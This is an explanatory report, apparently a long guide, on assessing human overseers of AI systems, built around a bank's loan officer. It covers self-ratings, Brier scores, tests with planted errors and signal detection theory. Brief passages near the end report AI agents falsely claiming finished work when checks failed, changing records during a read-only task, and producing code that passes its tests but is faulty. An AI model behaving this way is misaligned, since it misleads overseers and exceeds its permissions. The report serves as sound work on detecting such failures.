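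This also means the bank can't correct the loan officer's self-rating by discounting it, as it had hoped to. The pattern describes people whose test scores are already known. To find out that she is in the bottom quarter, the bank would have to test her, and her score would then be a better measure than her discounted self-rating. The bank shouldn't treat her confidence as a sign of incompetence either, because in all three of Kruger and Dunning's studies in the table above, the worst students rated themselves lower than the best students did, though only by 5 to 21 points. A self-rating of 8 is therefore weak evidence of skill.

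Two findings that don't depend on the graph are more useful to the bank. First, McIntosh and colleagues reject the dual burden, but they found that people who were worse at a task were also worse at telling which of their answers were right. An officer who struggles to decide files on her own is therefore less likely to know which decisions need a second look, whether or not she is generally confident. Second, people who use a wrong rule can be sincerely sure of wrong answers. Suppose the loan officer believes that a credit score of 80 means an 80% chance of repayment, but the supplier's scale means something else. She will feel no doubt when she approves a risky loan, and asking how confident she is would not reveal the mistake. The bank would do better to ask her what a score of 80 means.

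## What a self-rating can and cannot be used for

A bank can collect self-ratings with one line on a form, but they may be a weak guide to skill. The number of good and bad appointments they lead to depends on their correlation with skill, and the bank can estimate that number before it appoints anyone. The estimate gives little support for using self-ratings to choose overseers, but they have other uses in which a mistake does much less harm.

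### Accepting the half who rate themselves highest

Suppose 100 employees apply to oversee AI systems. Their employer accepts the 50 who rate themselves highest, hoping to get the 50 most skilled. If it chose 50 at random instead, about 25 of them would be among the 50 most skilled.

To see how much better self-ratings do, put skill (*x*) and self-rating (*y*) in standard units and assume that both follow a bell curve. Each self-rating then has a part that follows skill and a part, *e*, that has nothing to do with it:

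*y* = *rx* + √(1 − *r*²) × *e*

If the employer plotted every candidate by *x* and *e*, the points would form a round cloud, with equally many candidates in every direction from the centre. Candidates who are above average in both skill and self-rating fill a wedge of the cloud with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*) radians. Dividing that angle by the full circle, 2π, gives their share of all candidates. Since the employer accepts only half the candidates, the share of correct choices is twice as large:

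share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The correlations reported so far give these results:

| Where the correlation comes from | *r* | Correct choices | Skilled people among the 50 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | 0 | 50% | 25 |
| Verí's pooled figure for AI knowledge | 0.055 | 52% | 26 |
| The highest of the three pooled results | 0.21 | 57% | 28 |
| The average across many other abilities | 0.29 | 59% | 30 |
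| Canadian adults judging a test they had just taken | about 0.6 | 70% | 35 |

At the pooled correlation for AI knowledge, the employer gets one more skilled person than it would by choosing at random, and it turns away 24 skilled people who rated themselves too low. Even at a correlation of 0.6, which nobody has found for general self-ratings of AI knowledge, 15 of the 50 people chosen would come from the less skilled half.

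The same formula applies to a choice between two people. At a correlation of 0.055, if the bank always appoints the more confident of two loan officers, it will appoint the more skilled one about 52% of the time.

An employer may need overseers who are well above average. If only a fifth of the candidates are fit to oversee the system, accepting the half who rate themselves highest raises the share of fit people among those accepted from 20% to about 21%. Self-ratings are therefore a poor way to decide who can take the role.

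### Noisy tests and narrow groups

Correcting for noise in the test would raise the correlations in the table slightly. Verí gives a reliability of 0.71 for the 12-question AICOS-S. At that reliability, an observed correlation of 0.21 becomes 0.21 / √0.71 ≈ 0.25, and the share of correct choices rises from 57% to 58%.

The bank should not also correct for noise in the self-ratings, because it has to choose using the ratings people actually give. A psychologist who wants to know how closely self-belief follows skill has good reason to remove that noise.

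A narrow range of candidates also lowers a correlation. Height predicts success at basketball fairly well in the general population and much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If skill varies only *k* times as much in a shortlist as in the wider group, and self-ratings otherwise relate to skill in the same way, the correlation in the shortlist is:

*rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

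With *r* at 0.29 and *k* at 0.5, this comes to 0.15, which means 55% correct choices instead of 59%.

Researchers who study only similar people will therefore underestimate how well self-ratings work in general. That is unlikely to explain the low figure for AI knowledge, because most of its weight comes from a sample of adults broad enough to supply population norms for AICOS-S. The experienced loan officers on the bank's shortlist are probably more alike than the adults in that sample, so self-ratings may distinguish between them even less well.

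### When a job depends on the answer

Nearly all the self-ratings in these studies came from people who had nothing to gain by rating themselves highly, but candidates for a role have a reason to exaggerate. One way to detect exaggeration is to ask applicants which terms they know and include a few invented ones. In simulated job applications, people claim to know more of the invented terms than when they are asked to answer honestly, especially if the terms sound relevant to the job.

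If every candidate exaggerates by two points, their order stays the same. The harm comes when some exaggerate more than others. If the exaggeration is unrelated to skill and varies as much between candidates as their honest ratings would, a correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and skill falls to about 0.21. The employer also begins to favour people who are willing to exaggerate, which is a bad trait in someone whose job includes reporting problems. A fixed threshold doesn't solve this, because few candidates will write 6 once they know that the bank wants at least a 7.

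United States federal agencies relied heavily on self-assessment questionnaires to select job applicants after a 2010 hiring reform, according to *Chance to Compete Act of 2024*, a plan by the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. In Federal News Network's *More federal hiring reforms to come*, Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service says that people "tend to self-rate that they're an expert on everything". Hiring managers then receive lists of supposedly qualified applicants who lack the skills.

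Federal News Network's older article *Agencies struggle to find qualified talent through public job postings* cites a government dashboard on which relying on self-certified skills brought in qualified people about half the time. That figure alone doesn't show that self-ratings were to blame, since hiring can fail for many reasons. According to the article's headline, agencies struggled even with skills assessments.

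Congress nevertheless passed the Chance to Compete Act of 2024, which moves agencies to technical assessments of job-related skills and knowledge. The text in the Congressional Record (2024) allows an agency that finds such a test impracticable to use another kind of assessment during a transition period if it briefly explains why in the job posting. OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self Reported Assessments* now forbids agencies to rate or rank applicants by self-assessment, except in limited cases that OPM must authorise. The government's hiring plan set 30 September 2025 as the date for phasing out the practice.

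Replacing self-ratings takes longer than banning them. OPM aims for full use of technical assessments by the 2028 fiscal year, and its *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress* calls for sustained investment in developing, validating and sharing them. A bank that stops relying on self-ratings will face the same problem on a smaller scale, because it will need a test to replace them.

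### Questions about checking habits

Self-report has the strongest support when people report what they do rather than how good they are. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores on its scale of critical thinking in AI use, described earlier, predict performance.

In one study, 191 adults read twelve statements, half of them true, from a chatbot running on GPT-4o. They marked each statement as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. The chatbot supplied a working link to a relevant page for half the statements. For the others, the link was missing, broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each extra point on the self-rating scale was associated with 6.9 percentage points more accuracy, or a little less than one extra statement out of twelve. The scale accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy,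 a correlation of about 0.25. If it were used to pick the more accurate half of a group, it would classify about 58% of people correctly.

That is much better than the pooled figure for self-rated AI knowledge. Scores on the scale also seem to depend less on enthusiasm. Their correlation with a positive attitude to AI was only 0.14 in a sample of 290, compared with 0.55 for the MAILS scale in a British sample. Scores were moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.65 over two weeks.

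It is less clear why the scale predicted accuracy. High scorers did better mainly on statements without a useful link, and Lau and colleagues infer that they looked for evidence elsewhere. Yet the scale accounted for only 2% of the variation in how much checking people reported during the task. High scorers may also have answered "unsure" less often, which could have raised their accuracy because the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. That scoring is less suitable for a bank, where an overseer who has no evidence should say so and ask for help.

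The study also doesn't show how job candidates would answer. Scores were almost uncorrelated (0.01) with a measure of people's tendency to present themselves favourably, but these volunteers, unlike job candidates, had nobody to impress.

The bank can make exaggeration harder by asking about something it can verify. For example, it could ask how often she opens the payslip before looking at the score, then compare her answer with the system's logs. Verí recommends adding a short verification task to such questionnaires when an employer needs to know what people can actually do.

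### Admitting gaps and asking for help

A self-rating can also help an employer decide what to teach. If the loan officer says she doesn't understand how the system treats self-employed applicants, the bank can give her an hour with someone who does. If it turns out she already understood, the bank has lost only that hour. But if she wrongly says she understands and the bank believes her, applicants may be harmed.

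An admission of weakness is also more believable than a claim of strength when the admission could hurt the speaker. The same applies when an approver records which parts of a test report they couldn't follow. But people will stop admitting gaps if the employer uses their answers to decide who gets the role. The bank should ask about training needs after appointing someone, or keep the answers from whoever makes the appointment.

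A low self-rating should lead to an offer of help, not a rejection, because some people underrate themselves, as some of the Taiwanese teachers did. An empty list of gaps is weak evidence that an officer has none, since she will not list the credit score as something she needs to learn if she doesn't realize she misunderstands it.

Employers can also use self-ratings to measure how confident staff feel, including before and after a course. Verí considers this a proper use because the ratings are then measuring confidence itself. It becomes a misuse when the employer reports a rise in confidence as a rise in skill.

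### Confidence in each decision

A confidence rating for each decision is a more informative self-report, because the bank can later compare it with the outcome. The usual summary of these comparisons is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The person gives their confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The bank subtracts this number from 1 if the decision was right or from 0 if it was wrong, then squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares across all decisions, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

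Suppose the loan officer is 90% sure of each of ten judgments and gets six right:

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

If she had said 60% each time, she would have scored:

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

Her judgments are equally good in both cases. The difference of 0.09 is the penalty for overconfidence, which equals the square of the gap between her confidence and her success rate, (0.9 − 0.6)². Someone who said 50% every time would have given no information but scored 0.25, which is better than her 0.33.

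The Brier score removes the incentive to exaggerate, because a person gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A self-rating on an application form encourages exaggeration, since a higher number can only help the candidate.

A Brier score alone may still not show what is wrong with someone's confidence ratings. The overconfident loan officer and the colleague whose confidence didn't separate his right decisions from his wrong ones each got 14 of 20 decisions right. Both have a Brier score of about 0.22, slightly worse than the 0.21 they would have scored by saying 70% every time. The bank therefore needs to check calibration and the AUC separately.

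It also needs enough decisions. Someone who is right 90% of the time will get six or fewer right out of ten only about once in 80 attempts, so the loan officer's result above is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence. But they will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time, so a smaller shortfall in ten decisions is weak evidence of it.

Stated confidence can help the bank decide which cases a second person should review. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases the officer felt sure about, because a person who follows a wrong rule feels no doubt. For most real loans the bank won't learn the right answer for years, if ever, so it needs some cases with known answers to find out whether she is right more often when she is more confident.

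### Tutorials and feedback

If people judge their own competence poorly, an employer might try to teach them to judge it better. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people two sets of six logic questions. People answered each question alone, saw advice from an AI and then gave a final answer. The researchers made sure the advice was right on four of the six. After each set, people estimated how many of their final answers were right.

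In the first set, 101 people overestimated their scores. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% among people who judged their scores correctly. Their final accuracy was 45%, compared with 61% for those who judged correctly. He and colleagues conclude that people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI.

Ignoring the AI's advice could also have caused the overestimation. The AI was right two-thirds of the time, so people who ignored it tended to lose marks. Someone who expected four right answers, and would have got four by taking the advice, would count as an "overestimator" after refusing it and getting three.

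Between the two sets, about half the people took a tutorial of four more questions, which gave the right answers and explained why their wrong answers failed. Among the 87 who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, though this could be chance, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves.

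He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made modest people overconfident or made them less willing to rely on the AI by showing them its mistakes. If so, an employer who gave everyone the same training to curb overconfidence could make some of its best overseers worse at the job.

But regression to the mean would produce much the same figures even if the tutorial had no effect. The underestimators had unusually high scores in the first set and the overestimators unusually low ones, and both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%. People who had taken the tutorial were not significantly more or less accurate in the second set than people who hadn't. The benefit and the harm may have cancelled out, as the researchers believe, or there may have been little of either. Comparing underestimators who took the tutorial with underestimators who didn't would be a fairer test.

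Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, worked on confidence in individual decisions, because an overall estimate doesn't tell a person which advice to accept. Their volunteers read eight facts about someone, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers first compared three ways of improving calibration among 241 people who worked without AI:

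- One group had to say why their prediction might be wrong before stating their confidence.
- Another could bet up to ten coins, worth five cents in all, on each prediction.
- The feedback group first practised on 20 cases, with the right answer after each one and a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

The researchers sorted answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Considering the opposite answer and getting feedback both narrowed the gap compared with a control group, but betting did not. The control group had the worst calibration, yet it rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the opposite-answer and feedback groups rated theirs. So asking people whether they are well calibrated seems no more useful than asking them whether they are skilled.

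In a further experiment, 117 people made the same kind of prediction with an AI that was right 75% of the time and stated its own confidence. Those who had received feedback were better calibrated, rejected the AI's correct advice less often and made more accurate final decisions. Some of the gain may have come from practising with the right answers, since this group's predictions were already better before they saw the AI's.

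The feedback did not significantly reduce how often people ended up with the wrong answer when the AI was wrong, the outcome that matters most for an overseer. It led to more errors when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right. Ma and colleagues explain that people with better-calibrated confidence more often sided with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI. That is sensible on average, but it leaves them exposed when the AI is confident but wrong.

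### Explanations that make people less sure

A different approach is to show people how the AI reasons and let them notice where their own reasoning differs. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper in *Information Systems Research*, reports two experiments with professionals. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four flats, and a prediction counted as right if it was within 10%. For each flat, they could predict the price themselves or hand the task to an AI without seeing its answer. Some agents, chosen at random, first saw charts of how the AI weighed features such as floor space.

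Agents who saw the charts overestimated their success rate by 29.3 percentage points, compared with 43.3 points for agents who didn't. About three-quarters of this improvement came from lower confidence (43.7% with the charts, 54.2% without). Actual success rates were 14.4% and 10.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents with charts also gave more flats to the AI (54% instead of 41%), and the average error was about €184,000 instead of €335,000. If the AI had priced every flat, the average error would have been €114,000.

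The second experiment, from April 2025, found the same effect in a task close to the loan officer's. The researchers recruited 200 people who worked in finance or insurance and analysed data from the 152 who had paid attention. The participants predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans, and could again hand cases to an AI. Explanations reduced overconfidence from 11.8 points to 4.2 and raised the share of correct predictions from 63.2% to 66%. The effect on confidence appeared mainly among people who felt that the AI reasoned differently from them.

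Explanations lowered people's confidence but did less to help them tell hard loans from easy ones, which they still did poorly. In an earlier trial, people had judged 46% of the hard loans correctly and 81% of the rest, a difference of about 34 points. Without explanations, their confidence differed by only 2.3 points between the two kinds of loan. With explanations, the gap grew to only 5.2 points, partly because people also lost confidence in the easy cases.

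Lower confidence helped in these experiments because people could hand difficult cases to a system that did better on average. But an overseer has to object when the system is wrong. If the loan officer loses confidence whenever she reasons differently from the system, she may defer to it in the cases where the bank needs her to object. *Knowing (Not) to Know* itself warns that explanations based on a false pattern could mislead people and make them rely on the AI too much.

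Feedback improved calibration in two experiments, and so did explanations, but each pair of experiments came from a single team. There is much better evidence that an employer can make people's confidence more realistic than that doing so helps them catch a system's mistakes. Feedback also requires cases with known answers, which an employer could use to test people directly.

### Which uses are acceptable

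How far an employer can rely on a self-rating depends on what happens if it is wrong and whether anyone would notice:

| Use | Verdict | Reason or necessary check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning training around gaps that staff report | Acceptable | A mistake wastes some training time. Keep the answers out of appointment decisions. |
| Getting help when an overseer says she is unsure | Acceptable | A needless second look costs little. |
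| Measuring how confident staff feel | Acceptable | Report the result as confidence, not skill. |
| Learning about a candidate's checking habits | Acceptable with a check | Compare the answers with logs or a short verification task. |
| Choosing which decisions a second person reviews | Acceptable with a check | Test stated confidence on cases with known answers, and also review some confident decisions at random. |
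| Asking how well someone did on a finished task | Acceptable with a check | Score at least a sample of the work. |
| Ranking, accepting or rejecting candidates | Not acceptable | For AI knowledge, the result is barely better than drawing lots, and candidates have a reason to exaggerate. |
| Excusing a confident or experienced person from a test | Not acceptable | People who follow a wrong rule can be sincerely sure of it. |
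| Proving that a course improved skill | Not acceptable | Confidence can change without any change in skill. |
| Using a signed statement as the only proof of competence | Not acceptable | It contains no evidence beyond the person's own opinion. |

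## How to test an overseer with planted errors

To test whether its loan officer would notice a bad decision, a bank can plant errors in a few sound decisions and see which ones she flags. This is a small version of the empirical test that Langer and colleagues describe.

### Building the test

The bank begins by listing the errors that matter in the overseer's role. It can draw on complaints, past corrections and the supplier's description of the system's limits. For credit scoring, the list might include a monthly salary read as an annual one, a debt counted twice, and a record that belongs to another applicant with the same name.

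Interviews with overseers can reveal shortcuts that let faults through. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who oversee software agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks largely on their own. One shortcut they found was treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. An examiner of such developers should therefore include code that passes its tests but is wrong.

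Next, the bank collects sound outputs. Two experienced colleagues could separately decide a set of past applications without seeing the score, and the bank would keep those where both agree with the system. If one of these files contains an unnoticed fault, the best candidates will lose marks for finding it, so the examiner should recheck any that several candidates flag.

The examiner then plants faults of different kinds and difficulty, usually one to a file. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, uses one clean copy of each paper and three copies with errors. Every type of error appears once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form, spread across the three copies. A bank could borrow this design and give different versions of a file to different candidates, so that nobody sees the same application twice.

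Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial tools review them. The best system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. People may have the same difficulty. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the clinician has to notice what is missing. In a loan file, for example, the examiner could remove a debt from the system's summary but leave it in the applicant's bank statement.

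Planting errors by hand or with a simple program is safer than asking an AI system to produce them. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which people do samples of real work with an AI assistant. When they instructed the assistant to state a falsehood, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed the trick. They now insert the errors with code after the assistant replies.

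The examiner should also include correct outputs that look surprising, such as a large loan approved for someone who has a low salary but owns their house outright. Otherwise a candidate could do well by flagging anything unusual.

The candidate should have the same screen, documents and time per file as she would at work. The examiner must also decide whether she may use a chatbot. In simulations by Peh and colleagues, a current commercial model corrected every error in a draft in all 15 runs when it also had the source. If the chatbot can find a fault by itself with probability *f*, and a candidate relies on it whenever she can't find the fault herself, her chance of success is:

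*f* + (1 − *f*)*s*

Here *s* is her chance of finding the fault unaided, and *f* is the chatbot's chance of finding it. If *f* is 0.5, someone with no skill who uses the chatbot will find half the faults on average. That may be acceptable if she will have the same chatbot at work, but then the score describes the two of them together. To measure her own contribution, the bank should first run the faulty files through the chatbot. If the chatbot misses the fault five times in a row, the bank can be 95% confident only that *f* is below 0.45. It would need 29 misses in a row to be equally confident that *f* is below 0.10.

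The examiner scores both misses (planted errors the candidate doesn't flag) and false alarms (sound outputs the candidate flags). Candidates should say what is wrong with each output they flag, because someone who flags a faulty output for an irrelevant reason has not found the error.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A count of faults found can't distinguish a skilled reviewer from one who objects to nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates the two, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

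The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong. Faulty outputs give more evidence on average, but a subtle fault may give less than a sound output that looks odd. In the simplest version, the evidence follows a bell curve for sound outputs and another of the same width for faulty ones. *Detection sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

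The reviewer objects when the evidence passes a certain point, called the *decision criterion*, *c*. It is zero when that point is halfway between the two centres, positive when she needs more evidence than that before she objects, and negative when she needs less.

The examiner can calculate both from the hit rate *H*, the share of faulty outputs flagged, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of sound outputs flagged:

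*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Spreadsheets have it built in. It is infinite for shares of 0 and 1, which are common in short tests. The usual correction adds a half to each count and one to each total:

*H* = (faults flagged + 0.5) / (faulty outputs + 1)

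*F* = (sound outputs flagged + 0.5) / (sound outputs + 1)

Suppose two reviewers each check 40 outputs, ten of them faulty. Reviewer A flags eight faulty outputs and three sound ones. With the correction, *H* is 8.5/11 = 0.773 and *F* is 3.5/31 = 0.113, which gives:

*d′* = 0.75 − (−1.21) = 1.96

*c* = −½ (0.75 − 1.21) = 0.23

Reviewer B flags all ten faulty outputs and 20 sound ones:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
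|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Sound outputs flagged, out of 30 | 3 | 20 |
| Correct decisions, out of 40 | 35 | 20 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.96 | 1.27 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.23 | −1.05 |

B found every fault but is the less skilled reviewer, because B's perfect hit rate comes largely from being quick to object. The number of correct decisions is also a poor guide. Someone who approved all 40 outputs without reading them would get 30 right, ten more than B. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, points out that a reviewer's accuracy can change either because she sees faults better or because she has become more suspicious.

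The examiner should keep the raw counts as well, because the correction biases *d′* when sound outputs outnumber faulty ones. The person who approved everything would get a *d′* of 0.45 instead of 0. Ten faults are also too few to measure anyone's sensitivity precisely.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Suppose again that the bank's system gets 20 of every 1,000 applications wrong, and that both reviewers flag outputs at the same rates at work as in the test. A would miss four of the 20 errors and flag 98 sound decisions. B would miss no errors but would flag about 653, or two-thirds, of the sound decisions, and those applicants would have to wait while colleagues rechecked their applications.

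B's greater caution means catching four more faults but also raising about 555 more false alarms. B is therefore the cheaper choice only if a miss costs more than about 139 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs €5,000, the bank should prefer B, despite the lower *d′*, when a false alarm costs less than about €36. In the test, where a quarter of the outputs were faulty, the break-even ratio would be only 8.5, so a bank that judged the reviewers by their test errors alone could choose wrongly.

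The bank may have a better option, which is to ask A to object more readily. If A's sensitivity stayed the same, A could match B's corrected hit rate of 95% while flagging about 39% of sound outputs, compared with B's 66%. How far A should go depends on how rare faults are and on the two costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best rule is to object once the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one, where:

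β = (sound outputs / faulty outputs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The matching criterion is *c* = ln(β)/*d′*. With 980 sound outputs, 20 faulty ones, €50 for a false alarm and €5,000 for a miss, β is 0.49 and A's best criterion is about −0.36. A would then catch about 91% of the faults and flag about 27% of the sound outputs. Setting the costs is the hard part, because the bank has to put a figure on the harm to an applicant it wrongly refuses, and an applicant might choose a much higher one.

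A person's criterion can also change when they see AI recommendations. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, with criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people who worked alone. People with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

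Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their experiment tested lay people on word puzzles, which is too little to support that conclusion. The experiment is still a good reason to test the loan officer on the screen she will use. If the bank tests her on paper files without the system's recommendation, it may measure her skill fairly well but misjudge how readily she will object at work.

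### From noticing a fault to fixing it

An overseer can notice that something looks wrong and still let it through. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a framework for human oversight that grew out of a research seminar in Germany. They list three conditions for monitoring an AI system and two for intervening, and an examiner can turn each into part of the test:

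| Condition | What the examiner can do |
|---|---|
| The relevant information is available | Check that the evidence of each fault is somewhere the overseer can look at work |
| She detects it | Count the planted faults she flags |
| She interprets it correctly | Ask what is wrong and what harm it could do |
| She is able to act | Have her correct or stop the output herself, in a copy of the real system and with her real permissions |
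| The intervention is feasible | See whether she can finish it in time while other cases are waiting |

The framework came from expert discussion, and its developers tried it out by using it to describe oversight in four fields, including hiring and medical diagnosis. They did not test overseers with it, but its separate conditions fit what happened in an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026).

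In that experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden fault. The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. An overseer could not find this error by rerunning the supplied example, but could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

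People fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults with usable results, and the researchers traced where the others got away:

- In six cases, people relied on the automatic checks alone.
- In 23, they checked further but only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to check its own work.
- In five, they tested for a plausible problem that was not the real one.
- In five, they produced evidence of the fault but did not realise what it meant.
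- In four, they recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

Counting only misses would not distinguish people who never looked from people who saw the fault but couldn't repair it, although they need different training. Asking whether people had checked the code would also have been misleading, because in 65 of the 71 cases they had done something beyond the required check.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the faults. After missing one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Self-rated Python skill was a better guide. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, a correlation of 0.34. This fits the earlier finding that people judge specific, familiar skills more accurately, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.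 Experience with AI agents was unrelated to success.

### Staying within written limits

An overseer can also do harm by exceeding her authority. Suppose the bank lets the loan officer overrule the system on loans up to €50,000, and she finds a fault in an application for €80,000. She should pass the case to the person who can decide it and explain what she found. If a test rewarded her for correcting the output herself, she would learn to ignore the limit.

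Peh and colleagues therefore assign each decision in a test case to an owner. To meet the standard, candidates must leave other people's decisions alone and pass on what they know. Delaying or cancelling something that breaks no written rule counts as a false alarm, even if the candidate was uneasy about it. The candidate should raise the concern with the decision's owner instead. This rule suits routine lending, but where the written rules are incomplete, candidates could be marked down for good judgment. The bank should at least let them pause an irreversible action while they ask.

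A serious failure limits a person's result, however good the rest of their work is. For example, someone who puts private information into an unapproved AI tool can't make up for it by finding every planted error. To keep the list of serious failures short, Peh and colleagues include only errors that a competent person working without AI would almost never make, and that would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation.

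They also switch off the AI after the candidate submits her work, then question her about it. At the bank, the examiner could ask the loan officer why she overruled a score and what would have changed her mind. A lucky guess is hard to defend under such questioning, though the format may favour articulate people.

The researchers work for an institute that is developing this test as a commercial product, and so far they have tried the scoring only on simulated candidates. In one trial, they graded 155 answers an AI produced without human help, and only one passed. This suggests that copying an AI's answer rarely earns a pass. It doesn't show that people who pass do better work, and the researchers acknowledge they still need to compare scores with supervisors' judgments of real work.

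### Evidence from a Navy robotics course

The most direct comparison between a general AI test and one based on the job comes from a robotics course for the United States Navy. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) first used an existing test of AI knowledge. In one question, trainees had to pick which of four research fields is also a subfield of AI (the answer was natural language processing). The researchers judged several questions outdated or irrelevant to the work, including one about using irony to tell people from machines, and rewrote much of the test for the second group of trainees.

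Scores did not rise significantly on either version after the AI lessons, although trainees did better on short quizzes about the same lessons. Either the tests did not measure what people had learned, or the quizzes overstated the learning because they repeated the same questions before and after.

The second group also took part in a competition with practical tasks and a set of multiple-choice questions about naval scenarios. In one scenario, an AI model predicts landing-gear failures, but many of the engineers' reports used to check it say only "mechanical issue" or something equally vague. The trainee has to recognise that the model may struggle to learn from such inconsistent labels. For the ten people with complete results, the two tests correlated with the practical tasks as follows:

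| Practical task | General AI test | Scenario test |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and describing images for an object detector | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Explaining their choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Choosing and labelling images to train a robot's detector | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The scenario test was the better predictor for two of the three tasks, and Bogart and colleagues propose using tests like it instead of general ones. (They write that the general test better predicted the written explanations, but their table contradicts this.) But with ten people, the difference between the correlations of 0.70 and 0.24 could easily be chance. Their 95% intervals run from about 0.13 to 0.92 and from about −0.46 to 0.76, respectively.

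The study gives a reason to try job-based questions but doesn't prove that they work better. Its result agrees with the experiment by Jin and colleagues, in which skill at reading charts predicted how well students worked with a chatbot better than a test of AI knowledge did. However, the scenario test was still multiple choice. A trainee who picks the right answer about vague reports has been told that the reports are vague, whereas an overseer would have to notice that herself.

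### Verí's four-part battery

No single test covers everything an overseer needs, so Verí proposes a battery with four layers:

1. A test of basic AI knowledge, such as the short form of AICOS, or GLAT.
2. A measure of how people check AI claims, such as the critical-thinking scale by Lau and colleagues, with a short checking task where actual performance matters.
3. A questionnaire about how people relied on AI, which they fill in after working on a realistic problem.
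4. A practical challenge built around the decisions in the person's own role.

The results for each layer stay separate, and each layer can be a requirement that a person must meet before taking the role. Strength in one layer can't offset failure in another. For example, a high knowledge score doesn't make up for letting an AI agent change records during a task that only required reading them. An employer could also fail people automatically for some safety failures and score ordinary mistakes on a scale.

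The rule makes sense for oversight, because an officer who understands machine learning but never opens the payslip will still miss the misread salary. But each added gate excludes some people who are fit for the role. If a competent candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of four gates, independently of the others, she has only a 66% chance of passing all four.

The second and third layers also rely largely on what candidates say about themselves, so their questionnaires are a poor way to select overseers. It would be better to accept candidates based on their results in the knowledge test, the checking task and the practical challenge.

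Verí makes clear that nobody has tested the battery. No evidence yet shows where to set its thresholds, how often it would pass people who should fail, or whether it would work better than the practical challenge alone.

The fourth layer will also be the hardest to build for overseers of AI agents that use tools. Suppose the bank's system begins to request documents, update records and write to applicants by itself. Its overseer must give it no more access than it needs, notice when new information makes its plan wrong, and decide whether to let it continue, return to an earlier state or call for help. She must also check that the work is done, since an agent may report that it has finished when some checks failed or never ran. Verí found tests that cover parts of this, but no validated test for individuals that covers all of it. His search was targeted, not exhaustive, so he may have missed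 one.

### Coaching, unrealistic cases and unforeseen faults

Once candidates know what to look for, their scores may rise faster than their skill. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how well their first solutions had worked. They checked about as often as before but were better at recognising the fault when they found evidence of it. That looks like real learning, but one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

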